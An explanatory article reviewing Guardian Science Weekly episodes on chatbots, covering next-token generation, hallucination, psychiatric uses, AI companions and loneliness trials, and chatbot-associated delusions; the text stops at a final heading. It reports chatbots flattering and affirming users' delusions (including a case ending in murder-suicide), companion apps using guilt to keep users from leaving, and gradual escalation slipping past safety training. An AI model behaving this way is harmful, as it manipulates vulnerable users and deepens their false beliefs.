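# Madeleine Finlay's Science Weekly episodes on ChatGPT and other chatbots

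## 2023: how the programme first explained ChatGPT

*Science Weekly* is a twice-weekly podcast on science and the environment from the British newspaper the Guardian. Madeleine Finlay and Ian Sample, the Guardian's science editor, share the presenting. Usually one of them hosts and interviews a researcher or a Guardian reporter, and quite often the other is a guest. In a run of 18 episodes from spring 2023 for which the Guardian lists lengths, episodes lasted 12 to 23 minutes, and most were between 15 and 20.

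Chatbots became a recurring subject soon after the American company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in late November 2022. The Open University describes the launch as a sensation among experts and the wider public. A chatbot is a product that lets people talk to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Over the following three years, Finlay presented episodes on language models in psychiatry, AI as a companion, delusions among heavy users of chatbots, and a social media site for bots. The Guardian publishes a few sentences of description with each episode, which are the evidence here for who spoke and about what. The fuller explanations come from the guests' published work and other written sources, and are not a record of what anyone said on air.

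Sample, not Finlay, presented the first episode on ChatGPT. *How will ChatGPT transform creative work?* came out on 26 January 2023, the week Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. In the 15-minute episode, Sample asked Prof John Naughton, who writes about technology, how ChatGPT works, and the author Patrick Jackson how it would change publishing. They also discussed how the technology might develop.

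ChatGPT's ability to write convincing essays, stories and song lyrics prompted the episode. Two months after the launch there was little evidence beyond that impression, so an author could offer only a forecast. The programme does not seem to have gone back to check it. The episode descriptions that the Guardian published up to February 2026 include no other episode about what chatbots mean for authors or book publishers. Two later episodes on publishing, in 2023 and 2025, were about academic journals. The closest to Jackson's subject is an episode that Finlay presented in May 2024, which included OpenAI's dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson over a chatbot voice.

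### How a language model writes a reply

The mechanism Naughton had to explain is a loop. The program takes the user's question plus what the chatbot has written so far and splits this text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats these steps until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

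The probabilities come from training. BBC Science Focus' *ChatGPT*, an explainer written a month after the launch, describes a model trained on billions of texts from the internet that can predict the next most suitable word. During training, software compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. Developers later train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which changes the probabilities but not the loop.

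Suppose a user asks for a study showing that afternoon naps improve memory. The numbers below are invented, and whole words and phrases stand in for tokens for simplicity.

| Text so far | Some candidates, with invented probabilities | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| One study is | Smith 0.06; Chen 0.05; Garcia 0.04 | Chen |
| One study is Chen | et al. 0.60; and 0.30 | et al. |
| One study is Chen et al. | (2014) 0.12; (2016) 0.11 | (2016) |
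| One study is Chen et al. (2016), | Journal of Sleep Research 0.45; Sleep 0.30 | Journal of Sleep Research |

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step: 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.11 × 0.45, or about 0.0015. That is roughly one in 670. Almost any particular sentence is improbable in this sense, so the low figure is not a warning sign. The model has learned to make the form very probable, with a surname followed by a year and a journal of the right kind.

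If no Chen published such a study in that journal in 2016, the user has received a fabricated answer, usually called a hallucination, which is a false statement or invented source that a chatbot presents as fact. The program worked normally, in that each step produced a reasonable continuation of the text before it, but it never looked up the reference. A chatbot with a search tool still writes with the same loop, but it can pull real pages into the text first, which makes a real reference much more likely.

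### Why fabricated answers persist

Early examples of false answers were easy to find. The host of a podcast from Quartz, a business news site, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to its answer, he worked at Axios, had graduated from American University and had won an award from the National Press Club. In fact he worked at Quartz and had gone to George Washington University, and the award was fictitious. Each false detail is typical of a Washington journalist's biography, as one would expect from the loop described above.

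In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a partly statistical explanation of why better models still hallucinated. Some facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, for example, so a model can only learn the date from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of them wrong after its first round of training.

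The other part concerns the tests developers use to compare models. Many of these award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that abstains. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 minus 0.9, or minus 0.8. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers in this way. On their account, models fabricate partly because of what developers choose to reward, so developers can reduce fabrication to some extent.

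How often models fabricate depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise interviews with patients and reported a 3% rate of clinically relevant fabrication. This is a fairly favourable case, because the model can draw on the interview. Providing an obscure reference with nothing to consult is much harder. Still, 3% of a large number of medical summaries is a lot of errors, and they are hard to spot without going back to the interview.

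*Science Weekly* has offered little to listeners who wanted to understand fabricated answers. The descriptions from January 2023 to February 2026 show no episode devoted to the subject, though Naughton may have raised it in that first quarter of an hour, and guests on later episodes had chances to. Sample interviewed a researcher in 2024 about deception by AI systems, but that is a separate problem, because nothing in the process that produced the false nap study above aimed to mislead.

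### Psychiatry and patient care

For most of 2023 the programme covered language models only indirectly. In May Sample covered a brain-scan decoder, built on a precursor to ChatGPT, that could reconstruct the gist of a story someone was listening to. In August Finlay covered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency that offered people tokens for a scan of their eyeballs. Her first episode directly about language models was The Guardian's *Could AI help diagnose schizophrenia?* (2023), released on 19 October, in which she interviewed Matthew Nour, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist, for 16 minutes. Nour described his latest study and explained how models such as ChatGPT might one day help in the clinic.

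Nour told the University of Oxford that psychiatrists diagnose almost entirely by talking to patients and the people close to them, and that blood tests and brain scans play only a minimal role. Schizophrenia often disturbs the way people connect ideas, which can show up in their speech. A program that measured this disturbance would give doctors a number to compare with their own impression.

For *Trajectories through semantic spaces in schizophrenia and the relationship to ripple bursts* (2023), Nour, McNamee and colleagues recruited 26 people with a diagnosis of schizophrenia and 26 without, matched for IQ. Half of the patients were taking no psychiatric medication. Each participant had five minutes to name as many animals as possible and another five to name words beginning with "p".

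To measure how closely each word was related to the one before it, the researchers used fastText, a language tool from Facebook that represents every word as a list of 300 numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in 300-dimensional space. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so arrows pointing the same way are at distance 0. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "barnacle".

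In the animal task, the average step was 0.55 for the patients and 0.53 for the controls, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). The groups did not differ in the "p" task, where meaning is of little help. The team also compared each person's list of animals with the shortest possible route through the same animals, and scored it so that 0 meant a random order and lower numbers meant a more orderly one. Controls averaged −7.02 and patients −5.81, so both groups' lists were far from random, though the patients' were somewhat less orderly.

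From the paper's test statistic, one can calculate that a randomly chosen patient would show longer steps than a randomly chosen control about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference between the groups is real, but it is a poor basis for a decision about one person. The researchers wanted to know whether looser word choice goes with a particular pattern of brain activity, not to build a diagnostic test. In scans of 51 of the participants, they found that people whose choices followed meaning more closely when the task called for it had stronger bursts of a fast brain rhythm associated with memory. Nour and colleagues acknowledge limits including a small sample, correlational data and scans that usually took place on a different day from the word tasks.

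The study also could not show how well a model like ChatGPT would do in the clinic, because the version of fastText that the team used assigns each word a fixed set of numbers and cannot hold a conversation. The 2026 study of psychosis risk, which has Nour among its fifteen authors, provides more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues gave 11 large language models 678 transcripts of interviews with 373 people, about 78% of them at high risk of psychosis. The models had to judge from the transcript who was at risk.

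The best classifier, a version of Meta's Llama, was right 80% of the time. According to the published paper, it caught 93% of the people at risk but correctly cleared only 58% of the others. In a hypothetical clinic with 100 referrals, half of them truly at risk, the model would flag about 46 of the 50 people at risk and 21 of the 50 who were not. In most of its errors, it classified ordinary experiences as symptoms. False alarms matter because, according to the University of Oxford, many of the people doctors refer for assessment do not meet the criteria, and unnecessary interviews already take up a good deal of specialists' time.

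So Nour's forecast has held up in part. Language models can now extract useful information from psychiatric interviews, and the researchers found that performance varied between sites but differed little across most demographic groups. Dominic Oliver, the senior author, told the university that AI would collect information first, and clinicians would still see every patient and make the decisions. The researchers do not propose to let a model diagnose anyone. The funder Wellcome is paying £2.4 million for ARIADNE, a voice-based system still in development that would hold the first conversation with a patient.

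Two weeks after the Nour episode, Finlay turned to the benefits of AI more widely. The Guardian's *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* (2023) came out on 2 November, while the UK was hosting the first global summit on AI safety. Sample was the guest this time and talked about what AI could do for science. Mihaela van der Schaar, an expert in machine learning in medicine, gave her predictions for patient care.

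In this episode, "AI" covers much more than chatbots. A program that searches for a better battery material may never generate text, and its success or failure is little evidence of whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound. The psychosis study is one small check on the optimism about medicine. It supports the view that AI can take over some of the routine work around a consultation, but the number of false alarms suggests why a doctor has to remain at the end of the process.

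### Wooldridge on machine and human intelligence

Finlay's last AI episode of the year was The Guardian's *Can machines ever be like us?* (2023), a Christmas special released on 18 December. She presented it, but Nicola Davis, a Guardian science correspondent, interviewed the guest, Michael Wooldridge. Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, had been working on AI for more than 30 years and was about to give the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures on BBC television. He and Davis discussed how AI would evolve, what makes human intelligence unique and what worries him.

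The lectures covered some of the same ground as Naughton's January appearance on *Science Weekly*. Wooldridge explained how models like ChatGPT work, according to Learning on Screen's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023*, and trained drones to fly through structures in the lecture theatre to show how AI learns. He told the University of Oxford that he hoped viewers would come away able to navigate a field he called both the most exciting and the most hyped in science.

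In *What has AI taught us over the last five years?*, Mustoe quotes him as saying that human understanding derives from billions of years of evolution in the natural world. A language model has no such history, only the text that people have written about the world, and on this view that text is a poor substitute for living in it.

Wooldridge set out the practical side of the argument in a lecture on 18 February 2026, "This is not the AI we were promised". According to the summary in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), current systems are remarkable, but they cannot tell what is true and have no sense of the limits of their own knowledge. They are also inconsistent and "comically suggestible", a weakness related to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. People had expected AI to be remorselessly logical, but current systems fail many basic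 tests of rational intelligence.

Part of this explanation became outdated in early September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had solved a major mathematics problem. The Guardian covered the news in an episode of *Science Weekly* called "The week that changed maths for ever". Mathematics is among the most strictly logical kinds of human work, so it is no longer possible to argue that AI built on language models is good with words but hopeless at reasoning.

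The complaint about truth holds up better. Proofs are unusual because other people can check every line, as can a computer if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. A system can therefore produce many bad proofs before a good one, and the checker will reject the bad ones. Nobody has a checker like that for a biography or a summary of a patient's interview, where fabricated answers do harm. A proof also doesn't refute the claim about evolution, because Wooldridge is talking about where human understanding comes from, and a machine might reach the same result by a different route. No benchmark will settle whether to call what the machine has "understanding".

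Wooldridge has been sceptical of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. When the interviewer Johnathan Bi asked why it had gained such a following, he put it down to an argument about low probability and very high stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which is enough to justify some attention even from people who find the scenario far-fetched, as Wooldridge thinks most do. RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported in March that he had a more immediate fear, that commercial pressure on AI companies could lead to a disaster major enough to derail the industry.

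## 2024: chatbots as companions

Finlay's 2023 episodes mostly treated AI as a tool for doctors and scientists. In 2024 she turned to its place in private life, with a May episode on dating and a live discussion in September about whether AI makes a good companion.

### Dating concierges and the Sky voice

The Guardian's *AI, algorithms and apps* (2024) came shortly after the founder of the dating app Bumble forecast that AI "dating concierges" would filter prospective partners for people. Finlay asked Amie Gordon, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, whether AI, or science in general, understands what makes two people compatible. The Guardian noted that Gordon and the sociologist Elizabeth Bruch were designing their own dating app to learn more, which suggests that the question was still open.

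The forecast about the product has largely come true. Bumble is replacing the swipe with Bee, an AI assistant that recommends matches based on the goals and preferences users describe, according to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Tinder, Grindr and others were also rolling out AI tools, though many single people doubted that an algorithm could capture attraction. The launches don't show that AI can predict compatibility. To test that, a company would have to send some users on dates the assistant picked and others on random ones, then compare how they went.

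Two weeks later Finlay interviewed Alex Hern, the Guardian's UK technology editor, for *Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson* (2024). They discussed OpenAI's dispute with Johansson, an Alan Turing Institute report on how AI could influence elections, and the second global AI summit, held in Seoul.

Sky was one of ChatGPT's voices, available since September 2023, and not OpenAI's "new chatbot", as the episode's description calls it. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new, more expressive voice mode. Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Johansson's character in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said that it belonged to a different actor and was not an imitation. Johansson said she had turned down an offer to voice ChatGPT.

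In July Finlay talked to Hern and Jillian Ambrose, who covers energy for the Guardian, about how much energy AI uses. Sample presented the year's episode on deception by AI systems, with the researcher Peter Park.

### Prescott and Aitken on AI companions

The Guardian's *Live episode* (2024), recorded at the British Science Festival, ran for nearly 37 minutes, about twice the usual length. Finlay's guests were Sample, the Sheffield roboticist Tony Prescott and Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute. The description mentions that AI might help with young people's mental health and isolation in care homes, but also mentions a broad worry about technology's growing role in people's personal lives. An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that people use for friendship, comfort or romance. Prescott has written mostly about robots and Aitken about chatbots, which explains some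 of their differences.

In his 2024 book *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Prescott describes a downward spiral of loneliness in which isolation lowers people's self-esteem, which then discourages them from seeking company. According to the publisher's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Cure Loneliness, Says Expert*, an AI companion might interrupt this spiral by bolstering people's self-worth and helping them practise social skills. On this account, the companion should provide some company itself and help people return to human company.

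Critics object that a machine can't be anyone's friend and that building one to seem friendly is deceptive. In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) replied that people value many unequal relationships, such as those with pets, and that the effects of a relationship matter more than what kind of thing the robot is. On deception, they pointed to dolls and the theatre. An audience can respond to a character while knowing an actor is playing the part, and people can likewise see a robot as a social being and a machine at once.

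Aitken's September 2025 Financial Times column, *AI companions are not your child's friend*, gives reasons to doubt that comparison. People have attributed feelings to chatbots since Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. Modern companions are far more convincing and adapt to the individual, and Aitken calls the resulting belief in a mutual relationship a direct consequence of their design. A companion app is also available every night, whereas a play ends after a couple of hours. Children have told Aitken about AI tools that advised them to rely on their companions more than on friends or family, which is the opposite of what Prescott hopes for.

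Prescott's and Aitken's views are closer than this suggests. Prescott and Robillard noted that some young children and older people with cognitive impairment had been confused about whether a robot was alive, and they urged caution wherever a robot might take over part of a parent's role. Prescott also accepts that companies could design companions to keep people talking for longer, and that regulation may be needed. Aitken sees room for AI that supports young people's mental health, provided organisations focused on wellbeing lead the work. Many young people at a children's summit on AI wanted this kind of support.

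Much of the remaining disagreement arises because they have different products in mind. In 2020 Prescott and Robillard wrote that a robot could talk like an adult but understand its situation less well than a two-year-old. One remedy they suggested was an animal-like robot that hardly speaks. Unlike a robot seal, a large language model can give a teenager bad advice, and most of Aitken's examples are of harmful things that chatbots wrote.

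### How companion products encourage attachment

A companion app can run on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT. The developer or the user describes a character's name, history and way of speaking. The software puts this description before the conversation, and the model continues the text in character. The software can also save details from earlier chats, such as a sister's name or the date of an exam, and add the relevant ones to the text later, so that the character seems to remember them.

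*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that the character is also available at any hour, at little or no cost, and that users needn't worry about annoying it or being judged. According to attachment theory, people become attached to those they see as safe and reliable, and a chatbot can easily give that impression.

Aitken writes that companion chatbots offer "unconditional positive regard" and never challenge the user's ideas. Finlay's 2025 episode on delusions among heavy users also covered this tendency, called sycophancy. But developers can build a chatbot that disagrees. In 2024 Sample interviewed Thomas Costello about using chatbots to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs.

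Some companion apps also make it harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major apps, five of which used emotional pressure when users said goodbye, including appeals to guilt and the fear of missing out. These tactics increased engagement. Users have little protection if the company closes the app. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reported that when Soulmate shut down in 2023, a user called Mike felt he was losing the love of his life.

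In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested two of these ingredients, warmth and memory, in a trial with 2,028 UK adults. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. The researchers calculated a list of numbers that made replies warmer and more personal when added to the internal numbers of Meta's Llama model, and colder when subtracted. This let them adjust the warmth, and they randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings for a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks.

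People who used the warm versions reported feeling about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest setting put some people off. Access to earlier chats made little difference, perhaps because participants felt that the warm versions knew them even without it.

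The appeal of the warm versions faded. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

The attachment did these participants no measurable good. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups had the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and barely differed on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it measures the effect of warmth more than whether having a chatbot helps at all.

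In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games as a control group. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores did not reflect this.

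The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly assigned fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam was no better than the journal for loneliness, although it improved students' mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that people also need the chance to support someone else, in which case making chatbots more caring won't solve the problem.

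*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Consumer Research, reported a more favourable result. In its experiments, AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. This relief was short-term, so the result is compatible with the Canadian trial, since someone can feel better after a chat and still be just as lonely a fortnight later.

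Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10, P = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people went back to using AI. Those on the longer break also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, which may explain the increased contact. But 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the study is weak evidence about companions.

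### What surveys of users add

Trials are short, and most assign people a chatbot they did not choose. Surveys can follow willing users for longer, but they have trouble separating cause from effect, as does one large trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up slightly lonelier (β = 0.03) and more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.10), even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. Participants decided how long to talk, so some may have talked more because they were going through a difficult month.

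The voice results are relevant to the controversy over Sky. People who used an expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who used text. For the same amount of use, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but these advantages faded among heavier users.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. Increases in social use of chatbots predicted increases in emotional isolation, which they measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict less connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a spiral, because something else in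 people's lives might be driving both chatbot use and isolation. Still, the survey found no sign that chatbot companions break the spiral Prescott described.

In another survey, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it more at the start tended to use it more at the end, and heavier users at the end had lower well-being. The link from initial use through later use to well-being was tiny: one standard deviation more initial use went with well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Less time with other people statistically accounted for much of this link. But the researchers measured later chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced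 time with people or made up for a lack of it.

### Care homes and young people

Most of these participants were students or adults from the general population, so the two uses in the live episode's description need separate evidence. There is a little evidence on care homes. Prescott and Robillard cite a study in which Sony's robot dog Aibo reduced residents' loneliness about as much as a real dog did. They also cite a review of randomised trials of social robots for older people, which found some benefits but no robust effect across studies. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, only three randomised trials had tested whether social robots reduce loneliness in care facilities.

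Results for older people outside care homes are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a two-month study of 60 people living alone, in which the half who had an AI care robot improved on loneliness and depression compared with the other half. In another robot study, the reductions were not statistically significant.

Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the Canadian trial, thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated older people than to students, who have plenty of company. That is plausible, but isolation doesn't guarantee a benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek such support, so a trial with isolated people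 would be more informative.

Many children have started using chatbots as companions without waiting for trials. Internet Matters (2025), a British online-safety organisation, found that 15% of children who had used chatbots would rather talk to one than to a real person. Among vulnerable children, 16% said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend. Aitken's column describes lawsuits by the families of three teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Two of the suits are against Character.AI. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that the company has since moved to ban open-ended chats for users under 18. The kind of tool Aitken favours, from a mental-health organisation, would be a different product and would need its own trials.

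## 2025: delusions, and whether AI weakens thinking

Finlay returned to the politics of AI in the Guardian's *DeepSeek, weapons and climate?* (2025), released on 6 February, a few days before the third global AI summit, held in Paris. She and Dan Milmo, the newspaper's global technology editor, discussed the likely agenda, including fears of an AI arms race, the technology's energy use and the shock caused by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had made American technology shares fall sharply in January.

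Young people from the Children's AI Summit also explained their hopes and fears. More than 100 children aged 8 to 18 had met two days earlier and produced a manifesto for the leaders in Paris, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary University host world's first Children's AI summit* (2025). Chatham House's *Independent Thinking* (2025) reported that 60 countries there signed a declaration on "inclusive" AI, but the US and the UK refused.

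Later that year the programme turned to what chatbots might do to the minds of the people who use them.

### Morrin on chatbots and delusions

On 28 August Finlay interviewed Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist and researcher at King's College London. The Guardian described growing reports of people who had delusions after using chatbots intensively, a phenomenon nicknamed "AI psychosis", though this is not a diagnosis. Morrin had just released a preprint, *Delusions by design?*, and Finlay asked him who is at risk and how developers could make the models safer.

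Sapatkin (2025) reports in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* that Morrin's team gathered news articles from April to June 2025 that described 17 cases in detail. Some people believed they were having a spiritual awakening, had a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Others thought the AI was sentient or godlike. A third group mistook the chatbot's fluent, affectionate replies for real love. Several had first used the chatbot for everyday tasks, come to trust it, and moved on to personal or philosophical questions before becoming fixated. A later version of the paper, in *Lancet Psychiatry*, covers 20 cases.

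The preprint also describes possible benefits. Someone who hears threatening voices might find a calm, predictable chatbot a useful distraction from them.

### How sycophancy could feed a delusion

Morrin's explanation relies heavily on sycophancy, which includes flattery as well as agreement. Much of this sycophancy comes from the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its replies, because people often prefer agreement. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like".

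In the proposed loop, a user states a belief, perhaps tentatively, and the chatbot affirms it and adds detail. The user returns with more confidence and a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. The problem is made worse because language models write by continuing the conversation so far, which after a few rounds includes the chatbot's own statements that the belief is true.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites the case of a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. A friend would probably have told him it was just a receipt, but the chatbot told him he had a good eye and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry with him for switching off a printer they shared, the chatbot suggested that she was behaving like someone protecting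 a surveillance device. He later killed his mother and himself.

Some evidence supports both halves of the loop. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary findings that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain of their beliefs, and that chatbots become more sycophantic when users sound more certain. They also cite an analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Conversations tended to continue longer after a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. With only 19 people, it is hard to tell whether the endorsements kept them talking or the most absorbed users drew the most endorsements.

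A gradual build-up can also get past a chatbot's safety training. A model that would respond cautiously to a user who suddenly claimed to be the messiah may go along with the claim if the user builds up to it in fifty small steps.

### Why news reports can't show cause or frequency

No reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists choose cases because a chatbot was involved and the outcome was dramatic, and they rarely have the person's full psychiatric history. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may stop sleeping, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the heavy use is partly a symptom.

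Clinical reports have more detail but can be just as hard to interpret. In the first published clinical case of new-onset psychosis linked to a chatbot, a woman recovered, then relapsed while using chatbots heavily. But she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, so any of the three might have caused the relapse.

News reports are no better as a guide to frequency, because nobody knows how many people used chatbots just as intensively and came to no harm. Jongsma and colleagues (2019) estimated in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would develop one within a year even if chatbots had no effect. Reporters could easily find 17 heavy users among them.

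OpenAI's figure has a similar problem. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* points out that the estimate comes from automated analysis, which may have misclassified some conversations. The estimate also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT.

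The preprint suggests that people already vulnerable to psychosis are most at risk, and leaves open whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in anyone else. Possible risk factors include a family history of psychosis, lack of sleep, drug use, isolation and a habit of treating the chatbot as a god. In August 2026 doctors described a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who developed delusions while using ChatGPT intensively, at first for his master's thesis. His case makes it harder to argue that such delusions require prior illness, though a person can be vulnerable without knowing it.

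### Objections to the name

"Psychosis" normally covers hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions. Morrin told Scientific American that the cases his team studied showed only delusions. Hart (2025), in WIRED's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*, reported similar doubts about the label. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, had counted a dozen patients that year, though, who were ill enough to need hospital care and whose chatbot use had played a significant role in their illness.

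The "AI" in the name is also contentious because it suggests that AI is the cause. Morrin prefers "AI-associated delusions", which he called "perhaps a more agnostic term", according to the technology site Slashdot. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that the phenomenon continues an old pattern in which patients believed that radio or television was sending them messages, but the commentary accepts that a fluent, responsive system is new.

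John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, expected a wave of such patients at his clinic but never saw one, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). He and two co-authors have proposed classifying cases by the chatbot's role: a catalyst that brings on new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of a harmful story, or the thing the delusion is about. This is more useful than a single label, because a patient who believes that ChatGPT is spying on them may never have used it.

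### What patient records show

The best evidence so far on the frequency of chatbot-linked psychosis comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they classified 28 people, or about one in 7,700, as having it. That is fewer than one a month, which may explain why Torous saw no wave of cases.

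Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it. Among the chatbot users, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of this other group. In most cases (64%), the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it was rarely a catalyst. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they badly want an explanation for what is happening to them.

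Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. The excess fits the theory about sycophancy, but it could also be because many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about the problem and ask about it. The records would miss cases where clinicians didn't ask, so 28 is probably an undercount.

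A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had warned of this risk in 2023, also searched patient records. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the team found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders.

### Safeguards and changes by OpenAI

Morrin's team wants patients who have had psychotic episodes to write a "digital safety plan" with their clinicians while they are well. The plan would give the chatbot the themes of earlier delusions and the early warning signs, along with permission to step in gently if they returned. It could also include a message from the patient to their future self. The idea is sensible, but it can't help people who don't know they are at risk, and a patient who relapses can open a different app. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) also want developers to remind users that they are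 not talking to a human, detect psychotic content and have a procedure for escalating serious cases.

OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. In August the company announced plans to detect distress better, though Morrin told Scientific American that people who had experienced severe mental illness still did not seem to be involved in the work. In October the company said clinicians had found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

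Outside tests partly support the claim of improvement. Raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) saw GPT-4o claim to be conscious and reinforce delusions, whereas GPT-5 usually challenged them, but sometimes began a correction with a phrase that seemed to endorse the belief. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic statements. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which poorer users are more likely to have. Those users may also be at higher risk of psychosis.

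### Gilbert and cognitive offloading

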